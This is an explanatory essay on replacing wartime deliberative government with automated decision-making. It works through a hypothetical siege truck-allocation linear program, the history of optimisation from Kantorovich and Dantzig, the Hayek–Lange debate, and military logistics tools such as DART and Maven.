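# Automated decision-making and deliberative government in wartime

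## What does it mean to replace deliberation with automated decisions?

Governments at war have to divide fuel, transport, weapons, medicine and aid among people who all need them, usually faster than peacetime procedure allows. Computers already do part of this work, and some writers propose that they do much more of it, with less debate or none. Algorithmic governance is the use of computed rules or models to make, or largely determine, decisions of public authority. It is usually contrasted with deliberative government, in which decision-makers must give reasons, hear objections and answer to an elected body or the public. The distinction is not sharp, because a government can hand a computer anything from a small part of a decision to nearly all of it, and people use the word "deliberation" for several different activities.

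In a hypothetical siege, a region has 80 working trucks, each of which can make one trip a day. Each day the army wants 70 truckloads of fuel and ammunition, and the hospitals want 40 truckloads of medicine, oxygen and generator fuel. That makes 110 loads for 80 trucks, so 30 loads go undelivered every day.

### Advice, delegated execution, replacement

Suppose the governor has a program that uses stock levels, road reports and requests to propose sending 52 loads to the army and 28 to the hospitals. She can approve, change or reject the proposal. This is advice, and engineers call such a program a decision support system. Formally, people still decide everything that matters: what the trucks are for, which limits apply, and how to divide today's loads.

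Under delegated execution, the governor and her cabinet decide beforehand that hospitals get at least 25 loads, oxygen goes first, the army gets the rest, and the arrangement expires after two weeks unless the cabinet renews it. The program then assigns the trucks, and reassigns them when shelling closes a bridge at three in the morning, without anyone approving individual convoys. People still decide the aims, the limits, and whether to continue.

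When automated decisions replace deliberation, the program also decides how much a load of oxygen counts relative to a load of shells, and it can drop the 25-load floor when its forecasts favour doing so. People decide only whether to install the system and, if they have kept the means to switch it off, whether to do so.

How far software replaces deliberation depends on the decision. The same program could advise on how to split resources between the army and hospitals while deciding on its own which truck takes which road. It also matters who sets the aims. If a contractor chose the weights and no minister looked at them, that is not replacement in the sense used above, because a person still made the political choice, even though it was the wrong person and nobody knew.

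Automated advice can also come to function as a decision without any change in the rules. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that commanders and political leaders keep formal authority over the use of force, but military AI systems that filter huge quantities of data and rank their recommendations by confidence "compress deliberative time and narrow the space for political contestation". The essay is about intelligence analysis, surveillance and operational planning, where the stakes differ from those of a truck depot, but the same time pressure can arise in a depot. An official with 300 proposed truck movements to approve in an hour has twelve seconds for each. She is nominally receiving advice, but in practice she has delegated the decisions, probably without the floor, the priorities and the expiry date that a cabinet would have written down had it delegated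 on purpose.

### Three things called deliberation

Suppose that 30 of the 80 trucks are parked in a depot, and an angry colonel complains that people are talking while his soldiers run out of shells. He may be right, but it isn't clear what he would be right about.

The cabinet may still be debating aims, such as whether the hospitals rank equally with the army. Better facts about the roads will inform that debate but will not end it, because it is about what the trucks are for and who may have to go without. If the aims are clear, officers may still be doing staff planning, working out which trucks take which route, with what escort and how much fuel for the return. If the plan is finished, the trucks may be waiting for administrative clearance, such as a customs release, a budget code, a lawyer's opinion or another ministry's consent to use its depot.

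Faster software helps most with staff planning, much of which is search and arithmetic. It does not shorten the wait for a signature unless someone also gives up the right to sign, and a government can abolish a signature requirement without buying any software. A computer can end a debate about aims only if the participants agree to stop or someone makes them. A planning tool that cuts a job from days to minutes is therefore evidence that planning can be done faster, not that parliaments delay convoys.

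The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that clearance has some value. The essay grants that better design could cure many common faults of algorithms, such as bias, and that governments should weigh the remaining drawbacks against the gains in consistency and efficiency. Its deeper concern is with efficiency itself. It argues that liberal democracies depend on friction inside their institutions, where officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. A depot manager who refuses to release trucks because the order would empty the children's hospital is handling a clearance, but he is also reopening the question of aims, and he may be the only person in a position to do so.

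The argument seems right about the depot manager but incomplete as a defence of delay. The same unelected manager could be blocking a lawful order from an elected government. A clearance step protects the public when it makes someone give a reason openly, but not when a form just sits in a tray for nine days. Whether a particular step should be kept in wartime therefore depends on whether anyone ever uses it to object.

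Emergency powers give a government legal authority to act without some ordinary procedures during a declared crisis. They are distinct from automation, and a government can use either without the other. A governor who requisitions private lorries by decree skips the tender without automating anything, while a ministry can run a routing program under ordinary law. People who complain that procedure is too slow for war may want emergency powers, better software, or an end to the argument about hospitals, and it is worth asking them which.

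### Accountability after the fact

Deliberative government also requires decision-makers to answer for what they did. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, such as a transport minister or a supply agency. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a parliament, court, audit office, superior or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

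Each part of Bovens's definition has a purpose. Without the obligation, an official could give whatever account suited him. If the forum couldn't question and judge him, he would be delivering a monologue, which is why Bovens excludes propaganda and general announcements to the public. Bovens also requires that the actor face at least the possibility of consequences, whereas some theorists think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward, and because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still win redress. Consequences can include fines, criminal penalties, a minister's resignation, or simply the misery of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

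Suppose the southern hospital in the besieged region ran out of oxygen on Tuesday. Accountability means that the transport minister explains to a parliamentary committee why the hospitals got 28 loads and the army 52, takes questions from members who have heard the hospital's director, and may lose her job. Publishing the program's code and logs would not be enough. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since open records do not by themselves bring scrutiny by any specific forum. Asking the hospitals for their views on Monday would be consultation rather than accountability, because it would inform the decision before it was made.

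Accountability in this sense is retrospective, so the need for speed is not by itself a reason to give it up. A government with no time to debate each convoy before it leaves may still have time for an inquiry the next month. However, Bovens notes that accountability also works by anticipation, because officials who expect questions behave differently, and he counts a forum's power to veto or amend a decision among the possible consequences, which does take time. A later inquiry also cannot help a patient who needed oxygen on Tuesday, which is a reason to set limits such as the 25-load floor beforehand.

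Reviewing a decision afterward also requires evidence of how it was made. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement that follows much the same steps, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says the process involves establishing the facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to the conduct and to the reasons given. This is tedious but possible when one minister signed one order, but when a program reassigned trucks forty times in a night, it depends on whether somebody decided to keep records.

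### Who argues for replacement

Officials who press for automation mostly want to reach aims they set themselves faster, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy is an example. Even Albania, which has given an AI system the title of minister, has not let a machine set its government's general aims. Scholars who list the attractions of algorithmic governance also tend to focus on how well it performs. According to Reason, the philosopher John Danaher writes that some researchers think such systems could be faster, more efficient and less biased than human decision-making. The truck-routing program could have all of these advantages while the cabinet still decided how much the hospitals get.

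The stronger idea, replacement, is older than the computer. The engineer William H. Smyth gave "technocracy" its modern meaning in 1919, and a movement in the United States took up the word in the 1930s. Its activists, including Howard Scott and Marion King Hubbert, wanted scientists and engineers to replace elected politicians and make government more rational, as Salvo's *How Bot-Driven Governance Threatens to Undermine Democracy* recounts. In the milder technocracy that is now ordinary, elected officials choose the goals and experts choose the means, as many central banks do when they set interest rates. This resembles delegated execution, while the movement's version resembles replacement, except that the new rulers were to be people. The movement also had to assume that expertise can settle what a country should want as well as how to get it, which the milder kind does not need to assume.

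David Ronfeldt, who developed the idea of "cyberocracy" at the research organisation RAND, defined it as "rule by way of information" in a 1992 essay, reprinted in abridged form in Ronfeldt and Varda's *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)* (2008). Bureaucrats draw power from offices, budgets and official channels, and technocrats from quantitative skill. The essay's "cybercrats" would draw it from access to information, whatever its source, across the boundaries between departments and between government and business. They would be human beings, though some popular accounts treat cyberocracy as the next step towards rule by machine. Ronfeldt also foresaw "intelligent agents", software that would comb through data banks to its user's specifications. The abstract of RAND's *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992) allows for democratic, totalitarian and hybrid outcomes and warns against too much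 optimism.

A system that moves information faster can reduce deliberation even when people still make every decision. According to a 1984 study that Ronfeldt and Varda quote, the White House situation room and its communications networks helped presidents take control of foreign policy, and later let presidential aides cut out the State and Defense Departments, sometimes including the secretaries themselves. Fewer people took part in decisions, and some officials with formal responsibility did not know about them. People who stand to lose by such a system understand this and fight it. Attempts to build an integrated decision support system for the White House under Carter and then Reagan collapsed in staff rivalries.

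Few people openly advocate rule by machines, and those who can be quoted directly do not hold government office. Mo Gawdat, formerly chief business officer of Google X, is the bluntest. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, reports his view that the world will improve only if "the evil people at the top" give way to AI. He adds that leaders will have to replace themselves with AI or lose their advantage over rivals. These claims leave open who would choose the machine's aims and why wicked leaders would install a virtuous one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, sees government by machine as a danger. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) lists among his worries that people might let an AI become their philosopher king.

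The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more careful case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He separates "successionism", the view that AIs should take over at humanity's expense, from "handoverism", the view that people may serve their own interests by putting AIs in positions of control. He finds handoverism plausible if the AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the interests of the people they govern, but he acknowledges that the subject is speculative. His main argument is that the state is a provider of services such as order, coordination and redistribution. He says we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

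The difficulty is that laws, unlike rubbish collection, often have no agreed purpose. Alexander's proposals partly address this. In one, voters could elect an AI as president. In another, each citizen has an AI delegate, trained on their political preferences, which negotiates with everyone else's delegates and votes, though the citizen can override it and vote in person. The delegates would argue about aims at length on citizens' behalf, so this scheme replaces legislators but keeps something very like deliberation. A third proposal, about armies, is motivated instead by fear of tyranny. Once machines replace soldiers, a president who commands them can stage a coup, so Alexander would have the machines be loyal to democracy rather than to any person.

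Only the economist Yusuke Narita builds his case on speed. In *The Future of Democracy*, a 2021 newspaper article, he argues that shocks such as pandemics now grow so explosively that governments must respond at "superhuman speed and scale". Democracy, which has to consider public opinion, may then have to yield to "the despotism of science and the tyranny of intellect". The article proposes milder remedies than this diagnosis suggests, including pay or guaranteed re-election for politicians who hit targets such as GDP growth, fixed terms, and new states that people could join by choice. Automation appears a year later in *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (Narita, 2022), which has a chapter section called "Toward Democracy without Elections" and a subtitle that says, in English, that elections become algorithms and politicians become cats.

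The article's evidence is a comparison of countries. Narita and a Yale student, Ayumi Sudo, found that democracies grew more slowly than other states between 2001 and 2019, and that in 2020 they had more COVID-19 deaths per million people and steeper downturns. These outcomes do not measure how long any government took to decide, or whether it spent that time on debate about aims, on planning or on clearance. Narita comes closer to addressing speed when he says that democracies failed to adopt drastic measures against the virus. But a government may fail to act because it is slow or because its citizens do not want the measure, and a faster procedure helps only when the problem is slowness.

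## How does an optimiser divide scarce supplies?

An optimiser gives every possible plan a score and finds the plan with the highest score among those that respect certain limits, such as the number of trucks. It proposes 52 loads for the army and 28 for the hospitals, rather than 51 and 29, only if the second split scores no higher or breaks a limit. The formula for the score is called the objective function, and the limits are called constraints. If both only involve multiplying quantities by fixed numbers and adding the results, the problem is a linear program. Real allocation systems are often more complicated, but most of the problems they can have also occur in linear programs small enough to check by hand.

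### Plywood and air forces

The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich took up the subject when the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked his institute how to divide work among machines. His *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) explains the problem with an invented workshop that has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. The workshop makes an item from two parts, A and B, and the aim is to make as many complete items a day as possible. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of part A or 20 of part B, a turret lathe 20 of A or 30 of B, and the automatic lathe 30 of A or 80 of B.

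If every machine splits its day so as to make equal numbers of parts A and B, the workshop finishes 77 items. Kantorovich instead compared how many Bs each machine could make in the time it takes to make one A. A milling machine could make two, a turret lathe one and a half, and the automatic lathe nearly three. So the turret lathes should make only A, the automatic lathe only B, and the milling machines whatever mix makes the totals equal. The workshop then finishes 86 items, about 11 per cent more, with the same machines.

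Common sense is enough for seven machines but not for many more. Kantorovich reckoned that, for these larger problems, the standard methods of calculus would require solving tens of thousands or even millions of systems of equations. He found a much shorter method and listed uses for it, from reducing scrap to shipping freight. Katsenelinboigen writes in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that Kantorovich wrote his main book on the subject in 1942 and waited seventeen years to see it published. He shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

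The American version of linear programming grew out of war planning. George Dantzig spent the Second World War drawing up plans for the US Army Air Forces with desk calculators. In 1946 his Pentagon colleagues, who wanted to keep him from leaving for a university, challenged him to mechanise the work and compute timed schedules of deployment, training and supply more quickly. The military called such a schedule a "program", so the "programming" in linear programming does not refer to computer programming.

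*Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981) describes Dantzig's first model, which had no objective function. The model specified what each activity used up and produced, but an astronomical number of plans satisfied it. Dantzig illustrated the scale with the problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways, too many for any computer to compare one at a time. The people in charge narrowed the choice by issuing ad hoc ground rules. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided that planners must state their goal as a formula, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for finding the plan that scores best.

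When a formula replaced the ground rules, the generals had to decide how many spare parts a given amount of fuel was worth. A rule such as "fuel before spare parts" only ranks the two supplies, while a formula needs a number for their relative value.

The Air Force built a task force around this work in 1947 and named it Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) the following year. Two of its members, Saul Gass and Alex Orden, described it in INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007). In 1951 an early computer needed 18 hours to solve a deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. The Air Force's full plans covered about 25,000 activities in 36 time periods, or about 900,000 variables. For these plans the staff used "triangular" models, in which each figure follows from earlier ones. Such a model calculates what a given mission requires but does not choose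 between alternatives, so people still made those choices in the largest plans. This fits the aim Dantzig described in an interview in INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, to speed up what people were doing by hand.

### A hundred trucks and 150 escort hours

Suppose that the governor of the besieged region has found more trucks and can now send up to 100 loads a day, but escorts have become scarce too. An army load takes two hours of escort time and a civilian load takes one, and the escorts can work 150 hours a day in total. Both the army and the civilians could use everything she sent. With *x* army loads and *y* civilian loads, the constraints are:

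- truck trips: *x* + *y* ≤ 100
- escort hours: 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150

Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. The score is *wx* + *y*, where the weight *w* is the number of civilian loads that one army load counts for.

On a graph, the plans that satisfy these constraints fill a four-sided area with corners at (0,0), (75,0), (50,50) and (0,100), where the first number is army loads. At least one corner is always a best plan. The score changes at a steady rate along any straight line, so a planner who starts in the middle can move in a direction that doesn't lower the score until she reaches an edge, then follow the edge to a corner in the same way.

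The simplex method uses this fact by moving from corner to corner. With *w* at 1.5, it might start at (0,0), which scores 0, and move to (75,0), which scores 112.5. The next corner, (50,50), scores 125. The one after that, (0,100), scores only 100, so the method stops at (50,50). It can stop there because the area has no dents, so a corner that scores higher than both its neighbours also scores higher than every other point.

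The scores of the three serious candidates depend on the weight as follows:

| Plan (army, civilian) | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 1.9 | *w* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (50, 50) | 95 | 125 | 145 | 155 |
| (75, 0) | 67.5 | 112.5 | 142.5 | 157.5 |

The best plan is (0,100) when *w* is below 1, (50,50) when it is between 1 and 2, and (75,0) when it is above 2. The reason lies in what an army load displaces. While trucks are the only bottleneck, one army load takes the place of one civilian load, so it is worth sending if *w* is more than 1. From (50,50) onwards the escorts have no spare time either. Each further army load then displaces two civilian loads, and is worth sending only if *w* is more than 2. (At exactly 1 or 2, two corners tie.)

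So when *w* rises from 1.9 to 2.1, civilian supply drops abruptly from 50 loads to none, and 25 truck trips a day go unused because the escorts run out first. Yet at 2.1 this plan scores 157.5 points, only 2.5 more than sending 50 loads each to the army and the civilians. Nobody can measure the worth of an army load to one decimal place, so an official who entered 2.1 as a rough estimate would have cut off the hospitals' supplies without deciding to.

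The governor can rule this out with a protected minimum, a constraint that guarantees a group a set amount whatever the weights are. If she requires at least 30 civilian loads, the best plan at *w* = 2.1 becomes (60,30), and the score falls by less than 1 per cent, from 157.5 to 156.

This guarantee lowers the score only slightly because 2.1 is just above the switching point. At *w* = 5, guaranteeing the same 30 loads lowers the score from 375 to 330. The army gives up 15 loads in both cases, and a cabinet should be shown this figure rather than the change in score, because it doesn't depend on a guessed weight. Guarantees can also conflict. If the governor promises the army 60 loads and the civilians 50, no plan satisfies both constraints, and a person has to choose which promise to break.

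The model also assumes that the fiftieth civilian load is worth as much as the first, which is false if the first ten carry oxygen and the fiftieth restocks a shelf. When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that "we all know the world is non-linear". John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people whose problem fits the axioms should use the method and others should not. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the non-linear relations that planners meet. The governor could, for instance, give the first 30 civilian loads a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1. At *w* = 2.1 this has the same effect as a minimum of 30. Unlike a protected minimum, however, it stops securing those loads once *w* passes 6, because the optimiser then gives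 the army priority over them.

### Shadow prices

Solving a linear program also gives a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the best score would rise if one more unit of the scarce resource were available. When *w* = 1.5, for example, the best plan is (50,50), with a score of 125.

With one more truck trip, the best plan becomes 49 army loads and 52 civilian loads. The extra trip needs an escort, so the governor drops one army load, which frees a trip and two escort hours, and sends two more civilian loads. The score rises to 125.5. With one more escort hour instead, the best plan becomes 51 army loads and 49 civilian loads, which also scores 125.5. Both shadow prices are therefore 0.5. At these prices, the original 100 trips and 150 hours are worth 125 in total, which equals the score of the original best plan. This match holds for linear programs in general, a result called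 duality, which von Neumann outlined to Dantzig at their first meeting in October 1947.

With these prices, people can judge small changes without solving the whole problem again. Suppose a depot manager knows a route that would save two escort hours but use one truck trip. The hours are worth 1 point and the trip 0.5, so the route is worth taking. Kantorovich valued shadow prices for this reason. In his lecture *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he said that no one could centralise a large economy "up to the last nail", and that local managers needed figures showing how their decisions affected the whole economy.

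The prices hold only while the same constraints bind. If the governor had 150 truck trips, civilian loads would occupy all the escorts and another truck trip would add nothing. The prices also depend on *w*. When *w* is 1.9, a truck trip is worth 0.1 and an escort hour 0.9. The higher price for escorts mostly reflects the minister's own opinion of the army's importance, so she would be wrong to treat it as a discovery about escorts.

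### When the figures are wrong

If the escorts can work only 120 hours, the plan (50,50) is impossible because it needs 150. The best plan for any *w* between 1 and 2 becomes (20,80), so losing a fifth of the escort time cuts the army's loads by 60 per cent and gives the civilians 30 more. If the crews have already loaded the trucks for (50,50) and cannot reload them, the best remaining option at *w* = 1.5 is to hold back 15 army loads. That leaves (35,50), which scores 102.5, while a planner who knew the correct escort hours before loading would have scored 110.

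Robust optimisation deals with this by looking for a plan that works for every value within a stated range. If the escorts may have anything from 120 to 150 hours, the robust plan is (20,80), which scores 110 throughout that range. When all 150 hours are available, 30 go unused and the score is 15 points lower than it could have been. A wider range increases this loss. A planner who insisted on being safe down to 100 hours would send the army nothing.

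Stochastic optimisation uses probabilities to find the plan with the best average result, allowing for corrections once the facts are known. Dantzig opened up this field in 1955 with a paper on linear programming under uncertainty. Suppose that a good day of 150 hours and a bad day of 120 hours are equally likely, and that the crews must load the trucks before anyone knows which it will be. Loading for (50,50) scores 125 on a good day and 102.5 on a bad one, an average of 113.75. Loading for (20,80) scores 110 on either, so (50,50) is better on average. It stays better as long as the chance of a good day is above one in three.

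This method gives worse results on bad days, and it needs probabilities that may be little more than guesses in a war. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of uncertain figures. If 20 figures can each be high or low, there are over a million combinations to consider.

The choice between these methods determines how much civilians and the army each receive, even though it looks like a technical matter. Under the robust plan, civilians receive 80 loads every day and the army 20. Under the stochastic plan, civilians receive 50, and the army receives 50 on good days and 35 on bad ones. Someone who chose the method without consulting the cabinet would be deciding whether civilians receive an extra 30 loads a day.

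Both methods are designed for honest uncertainty. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, notes that stochastic optimisation can cope with unbiased errors, at some risk of being badly wrong, but that people also lie to planners about their resources and capacities. He knows of no good mathematical way to deal with that. The truck example shows how much the army could gain by lying. At *w* = 1.5, suppose it reports that its loads need only an hour and a half of escort each. The model's best plan is now to give all 100 loads to the army. The next day the escorts run out after 75 loads. The army gets 75 loads instead of the 50 it would have got with an honest report, and the civilians get none. An honest mistake in the army's records could do the same damage.

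Kantorovich, who knew this problem first-hand, admitted in 1975 that the data for planning often contained considerable errors or did not exist, and that success depended on giving people a personal interest in reporting correctly. He added that building such incentives was "not an easy job".

### Can a centre know enough?

Hayek (1945) made the best-known argument that planners cannot get the data in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, before the simplex method was invented. He granted that if one person had all the relevant information, a settled set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he objected that no one is ever in this position. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is standing idle, which ship is sailing half empty, or who has a surplus that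 could fill a gap. This knowledge is scattered among many people and often goes out of date quickly. A central office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, even when those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Market prices thus work much like shadow prices, except that nobody has to gather all the data and compute them.

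Hayek's remedy, market prices, suits a siege badly. If the governor auctioned the truck trips, hospitals would get oxygen only if they could outbid everyone else. Shalizi, who does not advocate central planning, notes that people's needs count in a market only as far as they have money to pay. Hayek's diagnosis, that planners lack local knowledge, holds up much better. A driver may know that a certain bridge floods at high tide when the governor's table of road capacities omits it, whether or not anyone charges for the trucks.

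The Polish economist Oskar Lange had been arguing with Hayek since the 1930s, when Hayek and Lionel Robbins maintained that no planner could solve the thousands of equations that determine an economy's prices. Lange answered that a socialist state could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. Thirty years later, *The Computer and the Market* (Lange, 1967) gave a much simpler reply, that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. It described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that is slow, may swing back and forth without settling, and causes gains and losses for various groups in the process.

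Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that computed forecasts of what consumers want would still need confirmation from the actual market. For long-term investment he preferred mathematical programming to current prices, but only once someone had set up an objective function.

Oskar Lange's "The Computer and the Market" is a good answer to the claim that planners cannot do the necessary calculations. It hardly addresses Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument, which is about how planners get their data. A computer that solves the equations in under a second can still route supplies over a flooded bridge if its data list the bridge as open.

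### What faster computers and AI change

Even the calculations may be harder than Lange thought. Shalizi cites an estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. He says a commercial solver in 2012 could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumes one second. But a plan has to treat each product separately in each place, so a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow need different variables. With only a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion variables.

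The best guarantee is that a linear program with *n* variables and *m* constraints can be solved to within an error of *ε* in a number of steps proportional to (*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> *n*<sup>2</sup> log(1/*ε*). If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long, so if the original took one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the number of steps depends only logarithmically on the error. As far as anyone knows, computing just the prices and leaving firms to trade at them is no easier.

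The thousand-year figure comes from an upper limit for arbitrary problems, as Shalizi acknowledges, and practical problems may take much less time. Dantzig remarked in 1981 that the simplex method solves most linear programs that arise in practice in roughly linear time, for reasons mathematicians had yet to explain. If this held up to 12 billion variables, Shalizi's one second would become about 17 minutes. A planner could not safely rely on such a long extrapolation from the problems of 1981, but the formula for the upper limit does not establish how long a practical problem would take either.

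Computing power hardly limits the governor. A plan for 300 kinds of goods, 100 destinations and 14 days has 420,000 variables, far fewer than a desktop computer could handle in 2012. Shalizi accepts that planning is possible within limited domains, given good data, and that these domains will grow with computing power.

Fixed requirements are a more serious difficulty at this scale. A convoy may need a lead vehicle and a medic whether it has five trucks or fifty, and the governor must send each of them whole or not at all. With such all-or-nothing choices, a method that stops when small changes no longer improve the plan can miss the best one, which may require a larger change. No general method is sure to solve these problems quickly, but they are often manageable in practice. Airlines have long used software of this kind to assign aircraft and crews, as Orden noted in his account of SCOOP's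 legacy.

Current AI bears more on Hayek's objection than on the arithmetic. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that powerful AI could record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and could let a centre take in and act on far more information. Both changes would reduce the advantage of leaving decisions to people on the spot. In slides for a workshop that year, they state the underlying principle as keeping knowledge and decision-making in the same place. Hayek assumed this required moving the decision to the person who knows. If AI can move the knowledge instead, a strong central planner becomes more plausible.

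In the siege, the driver could leave a voice message about the bridge, and a language model would turn it into a constraint before the next convoy leaves. This weakens Hayek's claim that such knowledge cannot reach the centre in usable form. But the driver still needs a working radio and has to think of mentioning the bridge, and people often notice what they know only when a decision forces them to use it. The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review also concerns predictions such as larger firms and less independence for local managers, a setting quite different from a ministry under shellfire.

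Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could let branches make more of their own decisions. Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, and AI could pass it to the branches. His example is a restaurant owner who can use AI to forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain. A hospital storekeeper might likewise plan her own deliveries, given a fixed number of truck trips and up-to-date shadow prices. Goldfarb also doubts that one can draw conclusions about command economies directly from a model of firms. His doubt seems right, and the two papers together leave open whether AI favours decisions by the governor or by the storekeeper.

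AI may also catch some lies. Software could check the army's claim about escort times against vehicle trackers and fuel records. A claim of an hour and a half would be suspect if every recent trip had taken two hours. But this works only where the planner has records that the army does not control, and the army will learn which records those are.

None of this supplies the objective function. Shalizi argues that planning succeeds inside firms partly because profit gives them a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A wartime supply ministry may have a computing problem no bigger than a large company's, but it has no profit figure to maximise, and a faster processor will not determine whether *w* should be 1.9 or 2.1. A later section considers whether a machine could choose such weights in some other way.

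Kantorovich often avoided weights by fixing the proportions of the goods, as when he required equal numbers of parts A and B. The governor could do the same. If she wants one civilian load for every army load, the best plan is (50,50). If she wants two, it is about (33,67). A small change in the ratio then moves the plan only slightly, without the sudden drop to zero. But as Shalizi points out, somebody still has to choose the ratio.

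He also sees a problem with letting citizens or their representatives settle such matters in outline. They can debate a summary of the plan, but officials must then fill in the details, which also involves value judgements. A cabinet that guarantees 30 civilian loads has not decided how many carry oxygen and how many carry flour, or which town gets them first. If those choices are left to the optimiser, they depend on weights that someone entered, quite possibly thinking of it as a technical job.

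In his Nobel lecture, Kantorovich listed some ways of coping when planners cannot agree on a single objective. They can compromise between several criteria, for example, or optimise production and leave decisions about consumption to experts. But he observed that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

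## What do armed forces automate in logistics, and what has it achieved?

Armed forces mostly automate the clerical side of supply, such as counting stocks, forecasting needs, matching loads to vehicles, and revising plans when something changes. They have used AI software for this in wartime since the Gulf deployment of 1990–91, and people still approve the plans. The software's achievements are harder to establish. Soldiers have used a few tools in combat and tried others in exercises, but many of the largest gains people quote are projections or sellers' claims. Combat use is the strongest evidence of these, but it proves only that staff relied on a tool, unless someone also worked out what would have happened without it.

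### DART and the thirty-year payback

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving an army to Saudi Arabia. Ted Kral, a manager at the research company BBN Technologies, proposed a program to help planners move people and equipment there from Europe. It became the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART.

Schedules of this kind take a lot of work to plan because each movement depends on others. Suppose a brigade's soldiers fly and its tanks go by sea. If the ship is going to be three days late, the soldiers would land with nothing to drive, so the planners should give their seats to another unit, whose own equipment must then leave earlier than planned. A staff can work through one such change by hand, but in a large deployment the next change arrives before they have finished. DART helped with the scheduling, and people decided what to send.

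DART is famous mainly for its claimed financial return. Victor Reis, the director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said it had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, repeats a broader version from a 1994 US Commerce Department report, in which DART repaid everything the whole US government had spent on AI research over 30 years.

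Tate gives no calculation. One would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, including half-empty ships and wasted flights, and that cost cannot be observed. Both men also had reasons to be generous, since Reis ran the agency that had sponsored the tool and Tate was introducing a volume of results from the research programme behind it, which had about $66 million to spend between 1989 and 1998. Planners did use DART in wartime under real pressure, but the payback is only an assertion until someone shows the calculation. The claim is also only about money and does not cover how many days DART saved.

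### Two thousand people or twenty

The best-known recent figure concerns the choice of targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This decision support system combines sensor reports, images, intelligence and the positions of friendly units to help staff select targets, and it sends the orders to the artillery once a person approves. The study takes the figure from a paper that Probasco published in 2024, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

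This comparison is too loose to establish a hundredfold saving. It compares one corps staff with the invasion of Iraq nineteen years earlier, when the enemy, sensors and communications were all different. A fair test would give both teams the same targets and the same rules for checking them, then count mistakes as well as people. It would also have to define who counts among the 20, because if engineers elsewhere maintain the software and analysts elsewhere prepare the data, some of the work has moved rather than disappeared. The evidence that the corps learned to use Maven is more believable. Its first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but two years later Maven was central to its targeting.

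Maven has since spread quickly, with 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences in every US combatant command by early 2026. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or sometimes days. He added that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot. His statement is evidence of combat use, but he was describing his own operation and was talking about targets rather than supplies.

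Faster targeting also makes supply harder, because guns given more targets run out of shells sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco address this problem next.

### Getting shells to the guns

They divide the Army's present system for resupplying its artillery into four steps:

1. Staff forecast how much ammunition the units will need, from the pace of the fighting, the planned targets and the enemy's situation.
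2. The units report what they have, what they have fired, and what they expect to need over the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
3. Staff check the reports, find out what is available along the supply chain, and write the order by hand.
4. Staff plan the deliveries and carry them out. They need to know which trucks and roads are usable, and they have to coordinate with depots, the receiving units, and the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

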